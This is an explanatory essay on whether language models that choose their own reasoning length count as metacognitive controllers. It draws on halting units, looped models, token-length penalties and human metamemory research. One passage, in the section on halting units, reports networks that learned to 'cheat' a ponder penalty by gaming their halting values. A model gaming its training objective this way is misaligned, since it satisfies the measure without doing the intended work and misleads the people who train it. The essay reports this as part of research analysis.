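# Can a learned system that sets its own reasoning depth be called a metacognitive controller?

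## What it means for a system to set its own reasoning depth

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student who notices that she has not understood a chapter is monitoring her learning, and when she rereads the chapter for that reason, she is regulating it. The psychologist John Flavell named the ability in the 1970s. Since about 2023 the word has also spread through research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed that research and found no clear definition of what the term entails for such a system.

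Many of these models now set how long they reason before answering. In a person, spending more time on a problem because it turned out harder than it looked would be a clear case of metacognition. In a trained network, the same behaviour might come from a much simpler mechanism, such as a learned habit of writing more whenever a question resembles a competition problem. A *metacognitive controller* would be a system that monitors its own thinking and uses what it finds to choose how to think. Whether any current model qualifies depends partly on how the model works and partly on how strictly we define the term.

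### Between question and answer

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first generates a *reasoning trace*, text in which it restates the problem, breaks it into parts, tries something, checks the result and often tries again. *Reasoning depth* is how much computation a system uses before it answers. The usual unit is the reasoning token, and OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Some systems instead repeat internal steps that produce no text, or attempt the same problem several times, and this computation also counts as depth.

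Developers produce this behaviour mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Outsiders can study the process in DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its traces and weights are public. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes how its forerunner, R1-Zero, was trained with rewards for accuracy and format. Its responses still grew longer on average as training went on, and its scores rose. It also began to reconsider what it had already written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively".

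At every step, the network scores each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to the scores. The reasoning trace continues until the software picks a special *end-of-reasoning token*, and then the answer begins. Because this token is scored and picked like any other, stopping needs no dedicated part of the network.

Outside software can also insert the token that closes the reasoning trace. vLLM, an open-source program that runs models on a server, counts tokens from the start of the trace and forces the closing token once the count reaches a limit, as vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains. The operator can add a sentence before the closing token, saying that the solution has to come now, so that the break reads more naturally. Someone who reads the finished trace may then think the model decided to stop, when the software ended the trace because it reached the limit.

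Longer traces can help because the model can build on what it has already written, by carrying a result forward, catching a slip or dropping a bad approach. They can also waste effort. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 tends to "ruminate", going back over ways of framing the problem that it had already explored, and that capping its tokens significantly reduced compute with only a small effect on performance. Longer traces can also make answers worse. On mathematics problems, R1 did best within a certain range of lengths for each problem, its "sweet spot", and was substantially less accurate beyond it. A preliminary look at two other models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, found sweet spots in them too.

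These models all date from 2025. Lower accuracy among the longest traces also does not prove that the extra tokens caused the errors, since a run that has gone wrong probably goes on for longer. But no single length suits every problem, so a person or a system has to choose the length.

### Who or what chooses

The user can set the reasoning depth, most strictly with a token budget. In NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, a sample request asks Nemotron 3 Super to multiply 15 by 37 with a budget of 25 reasoning tokens. If the model reaches 25, the server forces the end-of-reasoning token, even if the working is unfinished. NVIDIA also describes a limiter with a grace period of a tenth of the budget, so that the model can finish its sentence. The model does not set this kind of limit, although it can stop reasoning before reaching it.

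Effort settings leave more of the decision to the model. OpenAI offers developers a scale from none to max, of which each model accepts part, and ChatGPT users move a slider from Instant to Extra High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Within any one setting, the models still use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. For GPT-5.6 models the setting is a ceiling, and they may use no reasoning tokens at all on an easy prompt, even at high effort, according to *Reasoning*, a guide to the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The same guide says that Anthropic and Google have both deprecated token budgets in favour of effort settings. The user's choice now guides the amount of reasoning more than it limits it, and the model decides the rest.

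In a different arrangement, an *external controller*, which is a separate program or model, decides when another model reasons further, retries or stops. Microsoft's "model router" for developers does a rough version of this. The router is a small trained model, but not a language model. It takes in the whole request, including any earlier conversation, estimates how challenging the request is, and forwards it to one model in a pool. It chooses a cheap, fast model where any capable model would do and a stronger one where the prompt needs deeper reasoning. The pool held 28 models in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026). Such a router sets depth only indirectly, by picking which model does the reasoning, and it picks before that model has generated any tokens, so nothing that happens during the work can affect the choice.

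Finally, the reasoning model can set the depth itself. Claude works this way, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. On each request, the model determines whether to reason and how much. It may answer a simple factual question without a reasoning trace and produce a long trace for a tricky debugging task. When it uses outside tools, it can reason again after each result. Developers cannot set a reasoning budget, but they can set a hard cap on total output and choose an effort level, which Anthropic calls soft guidance. They can also encourage a trace on a particular turn by adding a request to think hard at the end of the message.

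One product can combine these arrangements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its Instant model could determine when to reason, while a separate Auto mode continued to route queries between models. The blogger Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that he had been unsure whether OpenAI was moving away from the router.

A model must set its own reasoning depth to count as a metacognitive controller, but that is not enough. Anthropic writes that Claude weighs the complexity of the input. Taken literally, that is a judgement about the question, and Microsoft's router makes one too. A controller inside the network could still have no information about what the network does after the question arrives.

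### The vocabulary of monitoring and control

The psychologists Nelson and Narens, writing about human memory, introduced terms that help describe what information a controller uses. The *object level* is the process that works on the problem, and the *meta level* is the process that monitors and directs that work. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. *Control* is the meta level's influence on the object level, which can make it start, continue, switch or stop. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, draws the same distinction between levels by separating what a model knows from whether it knows what it knows. In a language model, the two levels need not be separate parts, since one set of weights may do both jobs.

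A *confidence signal* is any quantity, internal or reported, that tracks how likely the system is to be right. It can be a sentence in the trace, such as "I am fairly sure", or a pattern of activity that never appears there. To look for hidden signals, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes to produce its next token. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use *activation steering*, in which they add a chosen vector to the activations and see what changes in the behaviour.

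### Three toy controllers

Suppose three systems solve mathematics problems equally well and differ only in how they set their depth.

The *question-based controller* uses only features of the question, such as its topic and length. Before reasoning starts, it scores the question's difficulty from 1 to 10 and allots 200 tokens per point, and it never revises that allotment.

The *state-based controller* uses a signal about how the system's own processing is going. After every 100 tokens, it estimates the chance that the answer would be right if the reasoning stopped there, and it ends the reasoning once the estimate reaches 0.90.

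The *self-representing controller* has the same running estimate and threshold as the state-based controller, but it also represents the estimate as being about itself. Instead of just the number 0.42, it holds something closer to "my chance of being right, as things stand, is 0.42", in a form that other parts of the system can use.

Now give each of them three questions. The numbers are invented.

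| Question | Difficulty score | Tokens, question-based | Estimate at the start | Rise per 100 tokens | Tokens, state-based | Tokens, self-representing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-digit multiplication | 1 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 200 | 200 |
| A word problem | 4 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 800 | 800 |
| An olympiad problem | 9 | 1,800 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

A researcher who plots tokens against difficulty gets the same three points from every system. The exact match is contrived, but the problem would remain with messier numbers. All three controllers use more tokens on harder questions, so the researcher cannot tell from that pattern which controller a system has, or whether it has one at all. A program that does long multiplication by rote also writes more lines for longer numbers, only because the method has more steps.

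Holding the question fixed and varying the processing shows how the two controllers differ. If, in a second run of the olympiad problem, the system finds a symmetry after 600 tokens that makes the rest easy, the estimate jumps to 0.93 at a point where it would otherwise have been 0.42. The state-based controller stops there, while the question-based controller continues to 1,800 tokens because the question has not changed.

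The self-representing controller also stops at 600, so this test does not separate it from the state-based one. A test that separates them has to make it matter whose chance the number describes. One such test would give both systems an estimate of 0.93 that belongs to some other solver. In the state-based controller, that number would trigger the threshold as long as it arrived in the right slot, regardless of its source. The self-representing controller would at least be able to disregard it.

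The worry applies to real models, since R1's reasoning depth tracks difficulty but R1 controls that depth poorly. Marjanović and colleagues gave it garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong parse halfway through (a standard example is "The old man the boat"). Its reasoning traces were longer on the sentences that people find hard. But R1 also produced long, looping reasoning about the plain sentences used for comparison, and it struggled to keep to token budgets stated in the prompt. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that it cannot modulate the length of its own reasoning. That conclusion may be a little strong, since counting one's own tokens is a different skill from knowing when one is done.

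### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers disagree about what a system must do, beyond reasoning longer on hard questions, to count as a metacognitive controller. Liu and colleagues found the word "metacognitive" applied to anything from simply reflecting on and revising an answer to demonstrably changing strategy when the task changes. On an engineer's view, training has produced a stopping rule, and calling it "metacognitive" adds nothing to that description. On a view from cognitive psychology, monitoring plus control is enough, so the state-based controller already qualifies. In decision theory, the test is whether the system chooses each further piece of reasoning by the expected gain in outcome minus a penalty for the extra reasoning. Some philosophers also require the system to represent its own mental states as its own, which only the self-representing controller does among the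 toy systems.

The views part on four points, and experiments can bear on each:

1. Is the signal that sets the depth about the system itself, or only about the question?
2. Do signals of confidence and progress cause the system to continue or stop, or do they merely accompany what it would have done anyway?
3. Does the reasoning go where it is worth most?
4. Does the system choose between strategies as well as between lengths, and does its control carry over to cases unlike those it trained on?

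## The view that it is only a learned stopping rule

A developer can train a network with a reward for right answers and a penalty for every step of computation. Stopping too early or too late reduces the reward, so training weakens whatever caused the mistake. After enough problems, the network stops at roughly the point that earns the most reward. It can learn to do this without representing anything about its own thinking. On the deflationary view, this explanation is complete, and once we know the stopping rule, calling the network "metacognitive" doesn't help us predict anything more about what it will do.

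The view is easy to state precisely, because engineers have built many such rules and can write them down in full.

### Halting units

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a network a way to decide how many times to apply the same layers to an input. The method, ACT for short, adds one extra output, the halting unit. After step n the unit computes

hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b)

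where sₙ is the network's internal state, W and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 0.99. With halting values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the total runs 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, so the network stops after the third step. Its output is a weighted average of the three steps' outputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3 and the remainder R needed to make them sum to 1, here 0.5.

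Left to itself, such a network tends to go on for as long as it can. Graves therefore added a "ponder cost" to the loss, the number that training pushes down:

loss = prediction error + τ × (N + R)

The ponder cost in the example is 3.5, and the loss multiplies it by τ. Graves's derivative of this loss shows that, to a first approximation, training raises the halting value at an early step whenever moving weight there from the final step would add less than τ to the error. The training algorithm makes this comparison between error and computation, while the finished network contains only a weighted sum and a threshold.

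The behaviour can still look thoughtful. Graves tested networks on parity, the task of deciding whether a list of up to 64 binary digits holds an odd number of ones. Adding ACT with a small penalty for extra steps cut the error rate from almost 40% to below 5%, where guessing would give 50%. On Wikipedia text, the network used more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the spaces between words.

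A footnote in the same work supports the deflationary view more than any of the results do. When Graves penalized the expected number of steps instead of the total, the networks learned to "cheat" by using the halting values to reduce the penalty. They set the first halting value just below the threshold and the next ones to zero, then halted when it suited the task. They also made their final states so large that these dominated the average despite their tiny weight. *LT2* (2026), a recent language model design that reuses ACT's rule, describes the halting value as the model's estimate of the probability that no further iterations are needed, but the formula does not guarantee that interpretation.

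Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, turned the halting values into proper probabilities. Here λₙ is the chance of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped before, so the chance of stopping at exactly step n is

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

The values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 now give 0.2, 0.24 and about 0.34, with 0.22 left for later steps. PonderNet scores the prediction at every step and averages the errors:

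loss = Σ pₙ × errorₙ + β × KL(p ‖ geometric prior)

The KL term measures how far the stopping distribution differs from a fixed geometric prior, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. The prior pulls the network towards a typical number of steps and keeps some probability on every number. In use, the network stops after each step n with probability λₙ.

On parity, PonderNet used about three steps even when its prior averaged ten. Banino and colleagues then trained it on lists with up to 48 non-zero elements and tested it on lists with 49 to 96. It was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet used about five steps on these lists, nearly twice as many as before, but it decided when to stop by a weighted random draw, with the weighting computed from the network's state.

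### Halting in looped language models

Both algorithms are old, but methods derived from them are used in *looped* or *recurrent-depth* language models. These models pass each token through the same block of layers several times, so their reasoning depth is the number of loops, and the loops produce no text. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released Ouro, a family of these models with up to four loops. Ouro's exit gate has the same form as PonderNet's, and a token exits at the first loop where the summed exit probability passes a threshold set by the operator.

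Ouro's second training stage comes close to a textbook case for the deflationist. With the rest of the model frozen, training measures how much each loop reduced the prediction error and turns the improvement into a label:

label for "continue" = σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

The gate then learns to predict the label, so it learns whether one more loop will bring more than a fixed amount of improvement. But the formula counts a negative improvement as zero, and its constants give even a loop that doesn't help a label of about 0.44, which is only a weak signal to stop.

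Ouro's gate learned less than its description suggests. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that tokens mostly exit at the second or third loop, almost never at the first, and usually at the same loop as the previous token. They conclude that this undermines the claim that Ouro adjusts its computation to difficulty. They attribute the pattern to the first training stage, which pushes every token towards the same even spread of exits regardless of difficulty, and propose applying that pressure only to the average over many tokens. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that the gate's mean exit probability hardly changes when noise disturbs Ouro's processing. The loops may absorb much of that noise, so this result does not necessarily mean the gate is insensitive to disturbances.

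The gate still has some use. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that, on grade-school mathematics, exits that varied by token beat every fixed number of loops at the same average depth. Mishra and colleagues found that letting about a fifth of generated tokens go past the second loop raised scores by roughly ten points in one reasoning version of Ouro.

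It can also be a mistake to read a halting head's probabilities as self-assessment. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models from scratch with a maximum of eight iterations. In a model with 370 million parameters, the head's probabilities implied an average of 3.7 iterations per token, but the tokens ran for about 7.8. The usual rule stops a token once its cumulative stopping probability reaches 90%, so a token with 18% of its probability on the last iteration has to run all eight. Anyone who took 3.7 as the model's estimate of how many iterations it needed would have underestimated the number it ran by about half. Wu and colleagues trace the problem to a training loss that never scores the single state at which a token stops.

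Much simpler signals do about as well as learned gates. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared Ouro's gate with simple thresholds, such as stopping when the top prediction is probable enough or when the internal state has stopped changing. Over twelve pairings of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, though several of the differences were small. They also trained small models on modular arithmetic. The best model trained without a gate reached 95% accuracy with a confidence threshold and about 1.4 loops on average, while the models with learned gates needed 2.8 or more.

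Some models have no trained halting unit. The one in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) stops when two successive steps give nearly the same prediction. It still took an average of 3.5 more steps on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. *Recurrent-Depth VLA* (2026) uses the same idea to control a robot. The loop ends once the squared difference between successive proposed actions falls below a set value, which the paper says lets the model "self-regulate". A deflationist would reply that this regulation consists of a subtraction and a comparison. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a clear trend towards such simple mechanisms.

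### Putting a price on reasoning tokens

The reasoning models behind current chatbots usually have no separate halting unit. They stop when the software picks the end-of-reasoning token, and reinforcement learning can shape that choice through the reward. The simplest reward with a price on length is

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − c × (number of reasoning tokens)

The length penalty differs between papers. Arora and Zanette (2025), for example, apply it only to correct answers and compare each answer's length with that of other correct answers to the same question.

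The profitable moment follows from the reward. Let qₜ be the chance that the answer would be right if reasoning stopped after t tokens. Stopping now earns qₜ − ct on average, and stopping k tokens later earns the expected value of qₜ₊ₖ, minus c(t + k). The ct cancels, and stopping now is best when, for every k,

E[qₜ₊ₖ] − qₜ ≤ ck

so that no continuation is expected to raise accuracy by more than it costs. (Strictly, the condition must also cover plans that stop sooner or later depending on what turns up.) The left side minus the right is what decision theorists call the value of computation.

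Suppose each block of 100 tokens carries a penalty of 0.01, equal to one percentage point of accuracy. If successive blocks raise the chance of a right answer by 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005, and later blocks raise it by less, the best place to stop is after the fourth. A rule that looks only one block ahead can stop too early, because two blocks that add nothing may come before one that raises the chance by 0.50.

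Stopping early can improve a model's answers even when compute is unlimited. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes "latent overthinking" in looped models, which limits how much extra iterations can help on very complex tasks. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) reports that, on a set of hard science questions, always running four iterations scored 18 percentage points lower than the model could have scored with the depth chosen for each question. The whole gap came from questions the model got right with fewer iterations but wrong with four.

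Training can produce the right behaviour without putting the calculation into the model. Suppose that at some point in the trace the model picks the end-of-reasoning token with probability p. A basic reinforcement learning update changes the log-odds of p in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average reward from stopping here − average reward from going on)

The stopping token becomes more likely wherever stopping has led to higher reward. The model never has to represent qₜ or c. It needs only any feature that correlated with the difference in reward across the training problems. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained a looped model's stopping head by reinforcement learning on binary addition. The model was more accurate and more stable outside the training range than a PonderNet-style version, which often collapsed to a nearly fixed number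 of loops.

A system can set its reasoning depth fairly well from features of the question alone. Suppose that for each type of question, the chance of a right answer after t tokens is 1 − e^(−t/s), where a larger s means slower progress. If each token carries a penalty c, a policy that sees only the type does best with a fixed allotment of s × ln(1/(cs)) tokens, or none once cs reaches 1. With the penalty above, c = 0.0001, the allotments are as follows.

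| Type of question | s | Best fixed allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 | about 780 tokens |
| Moderate | 1,000 | about 2,300 tokens |
| Hard | 3,000 | about 3,600 tokens |
| Nearly hopeless | 9,000 | about 950 tokens |
| Hopeless | 10,000 or more | none |

This policy works longer on harder questions but gives up early on those it can't answer. It does this with a lookup table that has one row per type of question, even though giving up early looks like self-knowledge to an observer.

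The table does earn less reward than a policy that tracks its own progress when runs on the same question differ in length. Suppose half the runs on a problem use a shortcut and finish after 600 tokens, the other half need 1,800, and an unfinished run always fails. The best fixed allotment is 1,800 tokens, which earns 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. A policy that can tell when a run has finished uses 1,200 tokens on average and earns 0.88. Training therefore rewards the model for tracking its own progress, by 0.06 in this invented case and by nothing where runs don't differ.

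Attempts to decide from the question alone have had mixed results. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested methods that choose between reasoning and answering directly before any reasoning has happened. In one method, the model, a distilled version of R1 with 7 billion parameters, first states its confidence. This cut token use by 59% on school mathematics, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. On graduate-level science questions, it cut token use by about half, but accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%. Methods that used the model's internal probabilities performed better, though unevenly. None of the methods trained the model on a reward that penalizes computation, so these results are weak evidence of how good a trained question-only policy could become.

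The deflationist can point to cues in the model's own reasoning trace as well as in the question, such as a boxed answer or a third "wait" in a row. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) built a stopping rule on one signal of this kind. After each paragraph, software appends the end-of-reasoning token as a trial and measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, meaning how widely they are spread. Once the entropy stabilizes, the software ends the reasoning. On two sets of mathematics problems, this reduced token use by 12 to 22% without harming accuracy. Wang and colleagues also computed the signal with smaller models, using one with 1.5 billion parameters to stop one with 70 billion, and one with 4 billion to stop Claude 3.7. If a small model can detect from the text when a large model is done, the large model doesn't need a private view of itself to do the same.

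Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) present their method in *When Is Thinking Enough?* as inspired by human metacognition, but it still fits the deflationary description. When the trace reaches a word such as "Wait", software asks the model to score from 0 to 100 whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, and ends the reasoning if the score is high enough. This made traces 29 to 35% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues write that the model judges the trace from a "third-person perspective", as an external object, so it could presumably score a trace it did not produce in the same way.

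### Controllers that nobody credits with self-knowledge

Computer scientists were studying how to control computation long before language models. In 1976 John Rice set out the *algorithm selection problem*, which is to use the features of a problem to choose the algorithm that will do best on it. SATzilla, which Lin Xu and colleagues described in 2008, applies this to logical satisfiability, the task of finding values that make a large logical formula true. It computes features of the formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, predicts how long each available solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Some of the features come from brief trial runs, but SATzilla relies mostly on the formula itself, much as the question-based toy controller relies on the question.

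Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein went further in 2001 by studying *anytime algorithms*, which always have some answer ready and improve it the longer they run, for instance by shortening a delivery route. Past runs can be used to measure how likely a solution of a given quality is to reach each higher quality after a given number of additional seconds. Dynamic programming combines those probabilities with the value of quality and the penalty for time to work out the best policy in advance. For every combination of current quality and elapsed time, the policy specifies how much longer to run and whether to check again before stopping. Checking also carries a penalty, so the policy decides how often to monitor. If quality is the chance of being right and each token adds a fixed time penalty, the stopping condition is the one derived above for reasoning models.

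Chess engines do something similar under a clock. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, sets a target time for each move based on the time left in the game. It then searches one level deeper at a time and adjusts the target as it goes. It allows more time if the best move keeps changing or the evaluation has dropped, and less if the same move has stayed on top for a while. The engine's developers tune the constants in these rules by having versions of it play each other many thousands of times.

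| Controller | What it monitors | What it controls | How people tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATzilla | Features of the formula, including short trial runs | Which solver runs | Regression on past running times |
| Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor | Quality of the current solution and time spent | Whether to stop, and when to check next | Dynamic programming on measured progress |
| Stockfish's clock | Changes in best move and evaluation, and time left | When the search ends | Games between versions of the engine |
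| Ouro's exit gate | The token's internal state after each loop | Which loop's output counts | Training on the improvement from each loop |
| Wang and colleagues' stopping rule | How settled the next-token entropy is | When reasoning ends | A threshold set by hand |
| A model trained with a price per token | Anything in the question or trace that predicted reward | When the end-of-reasoning token comes | Reinforcement learning |

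The main difference between the last row and the other five is that nobody chose the monitored quantity, so we can't identify it just by looking at the design. The deflationist sees no reason to describe the last row in psychological terms when we don't need them to describe the others.

### Stopping rules in people

The same treatment works, up to a point, for human beings. In the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 for memory retrieval, a person choosing between two answers adds up noisy evidence in a single running total. When the total reaches an upper or lower bound, the person responds. If the total starts midway, with drift v towards the right answer, noise s, and bounds at a distance a on either side, then

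chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

With a and s both set to 1, the model answers an easy question (drift 2) correctly 98% of the time, taking 0.48 units of time on average. It answers a hard one (drift 0.5) correctly 73% of the time, taking 0.92 units. Moving the bounds closer makes responses faster and less accurate, as happens when experimenters tell people to hurry. The model reproduces all this with one level of processing and no second process monitoring the total. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied a test of the same form. For deciding between two simple hypotheses from independent observations, stopping at a bound needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates, so a single-level mechanism can be the best one available.

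Most of the evidence for the drift-diffusion model comes from quick choices, often lasting about a second, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Someone solving an olympiad problem has to find the evidence rather than wait for it to arrive, sometimes by dropping one approach for another, and a running total between two bounds captures little of that process. The model also takes the bounds as given, but people move theirs after an instruction or a run of mistakes, so something has to set them. A deflationist can propose that another learned rule does this, but a critic may then ask how that rule differs from a meta level.

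### The parsimony argument and the reply to it

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now called *Morgan's canon*, the rule that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will explain it. He wanted to restrain people who saw reasoning in a dog that had only learned to open a gate by trial and error. If we apply the canon to reasoning models, we should prefer the explanation that they have learned a stopping rule. Training explains why such a rule would arise, and we know that simple versions of it produce the right pattern, with more computation on harder problems. If a metacognitive description predicts nothing beyond this, we should not use it.

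The argument works against anyone whose only evidence is that a model reasons longer on hard questions. It is weaker as a general verdict, because a lower process is not necessarily a simpler one. A policy that stores separate cues for thousands of kinds of question may need more machinery than one that tracks a single running estimate of its chances of success, and the estimate would also cover questions that fit no stored cue. Morgan later added that his canon does not rule out a higher faculty where we have independent evidence for it.

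A more awkward problem for the deflationist is that some stopping rules, including the deflationist's own examples, work by self-monitoring. Stockfish adjusts its search time according to how the search is going, and Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor checks the current solution and acts on what it finds. Both are state-based controllers. Showing that a system has "only a stopping rule" therefore doesn't show that it fails to monitor itself, so the deflationist still has to say what the system lacks.

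One possible answer is that nothing is missing. The chess clock is then a very simple metacognitive controller, and the term was never very informative. But that answer gives up the claim that reasoning models are not metacognitive. The other answer is to require more of the signal, for instance that the system can also use it to change its method, or that it represents the signal as being about itself. Knowing how a model was trained can't then settle whether it qualifies. The same penalty per token could have produced a table of question types, a habit of reading cues in its own trace, or a running estimate of its chances of success. To find out which one the model has, we have to look inside it or disturb it while it reasons.

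## The view that monitoring plus control is enough

Many psychologists deliberately define metacognition broadly. On this functional view, a system is metacognitive when a meta level receives information about an object level and uses it to control that level. The information can be a sentence, a feeling or a single number, and the system doesn't need to know that it has a mind. A chess clock that responds to the progress of the search would count as a simple metacognitive controller. The question-based toy controller doesn't qualify, because it receives nothing from the process it controls.

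### Two levels and two flows

The view comes mainly from research on how people manage their own memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, proposed that the meta level contains a model of the object level, which monitoring keeps up to date, and that the object level has no model of the meta level. They compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone. A person who only speaks learns nothing about the other end, so control needs monitoring as well.

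On this view, a mechanism that issues commands without feedback is not metacognitive, and neither is a spy who knows all about a system but can't affect it. Two department heads discussing their departments don't qualify either, since neither supervises the other. A reasoning model could resemble the mechanism without feedback if it set its depth from the question alone. It could resemble the spy if its activations held an accurate confidence signal that never affected when it stopped.

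The requirement that the meta level contain a model is slightly stricter than "monitoring plus control" suggests. A running estimate of success is a very simple model. Nelson and Narens describe a student with a much richer one, which includes a library of strategies and an estimate of how fast each would work on each kind of material. If a meta level needs anything like that library, most of the stopping rules described so far would not qualify as metacognitive controllers.

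In their model, monitoring produces several different judgments, and each informs its own decisions.

| Judgment | When a person makes it | What it estimates | Decisions it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Before studying | How hard the item will be to learn | How to study, and a first plan for the time |
| Judgment of learning | During or after study, for items the person can recall | The chance of recalling the item in a later test | Whether to keep studying the item |
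| Feeling of knowing | When the person can't recall the item | Whether memory holds the answer anyway | Whether to search, search longer or study more |
| Retrospective confidence | After an answer has come to mind | Whether the answer is right | Whether to give the answer |

Suppose someone asks a student for the capital of Finland. Before the answer comes, she has a quick feeling of knowing, which determines whether she searches her memory at all. If the search finds nothing, she continues only if she still feels that she knows the answer and thinks it worth the effort. If "Helsinki" comes to mind, she says it once her confidence passes a threshold. Nelson and his colleagues found that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched for longer before giving up, but the feeling was unrelated to how long people took to give a wrong answer.

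The first three judgments in the table, which are all predictions, correlate only weakly with one another. A reasoning model might likewise have separate signals for how hard a question looks and for how well its work is going. A researcher who found the first signal in the model's activations could not assume that the second was there too.

The functional view doesn't require the monitoring to be accurate. Nelson and Narens treat a person as an imperfect measuring instrument whose readings can affect behaviour even when they are wrong. In their first experiment, in 1976, people's feelings of knowing were very consistent but barely predicted which items they would later recognize. R1's long, looping reasoning about plain sentences could therefore come from a meta level that monitors inaccurately, so it doesn't prove that R1 lacks one.

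### When people stop

The simplest account of how learners divide their study time is *discrepancy reduction*. A learner sets a desired level of mastery, called the norm of study, and works on each item until their judgment of learning reaches that level. Harder items therefore receive more time. The state-based toy controller follows the same rule with a norm of 0.90.

In 1988, Nelson and Leonesio tested how people allot their own study time. They told one group to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it, and told another to work fast. People spent longer on items they had expected to be hard. But the careful group later recalled only 49% of the items. Their much longer study time brought little or no gain over the fast group, which Nelson and Leonesio called the "labor-in-vain" effect. One likely reason, which fits a suggestion by Nelson and Narens, is that an item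 still in short-term memory feels better learned than it is.

Discrepancy reduction also has a problem in principle, because a learner who follows it will never stop working on an item that can't be learned. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, rewrote Nelson and Narens's model as algorithms for language models, without testing them, and one of their formulas makes the problem easy to see. It divides the available effort in inverse proportion to how easy each item seems:

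share of item j = total effort × (1/easeⱼ) / Σ (1/easeₖ)

If a system splits 1,000 tokens between two items rated 0.8 and 0.2 for ease, the harder item gets 800. If that item's rating drops to 0.01, it gets about 988, even though it now has almost no chance of being solved.

Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed that people study material just beyond what they already know, first setting aside the items they think they have learned and then working through the rest from easiest to hardest. Earlier experiments seemed to show the opposite, since people chose the items they rated as least well learned. In one of those experiments, though, people knew over 45% of the items and had to pick half for further study. Picking every item they didn't know would have nearly filled the quota, so the result didn't show which unknown items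 they preferred.

Metcalfe and Kornell had participants study lists of 24 English–Spanish word pairs, judge how well they had learned each pair, and take a test. To exclude known items, they had participants choose pairs to study again only from those they had got wrong. Participants chose half of these, and the chosen pairs had an average judgment of learning of about 37, against 25 for the rest. In another experiment, 28 students had 45 seconds to study nine words, three at each of three difficulty levels. They tended to pick the easy words first and then those of medium difficulty.

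Metcalfe and Kornell propose that people keep studying an item while they feel they are learning quickly and stop when the rate of learning, defined as the derivative of the judgment of learning over time, falls close to zero. Animals that leave a feeding place once it yields less food follow a similar rule. The rule limits labor in vain, because hopeless items bring no progress. It also lets learners drop an item that has stalled for now and return to it later. For a reasoning model, the equivalent of returning later might be a fresh attempt at the problem.

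In 2014 the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman proposed a third rule, this one for problem solving. In her *diminishing criterion* model, the confidence people require before they stop falls with time, so they settle for less the longer they have worked. The model explains why people tend to be less confident in answers that took them longer. With a fixed threshold, they should end every problem at least as confident as the threshold requires, however long it took. Ackerman asked some participants to rate their confidence at intervals while they solved problems. Their confidence rose as they worked, but they still ended the long problems less confident than the short ones. The drop was steeper under time pressure and when the incentives were low, which is evidence that people were lowering their standards and not just noticing that the problem was hard.

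Nelson and Narens had already suggested that people might lower their threshold after a search turned up no better answer. Oh and Gobet model this with an exponential form of their own choosing, multiplying the starting threshold by e^(−α × burden), where the burden counts rounds of search and failed attempts. With α at 0.05 and a burden of 6, a threshold of 0.90 falls to about 0.67.

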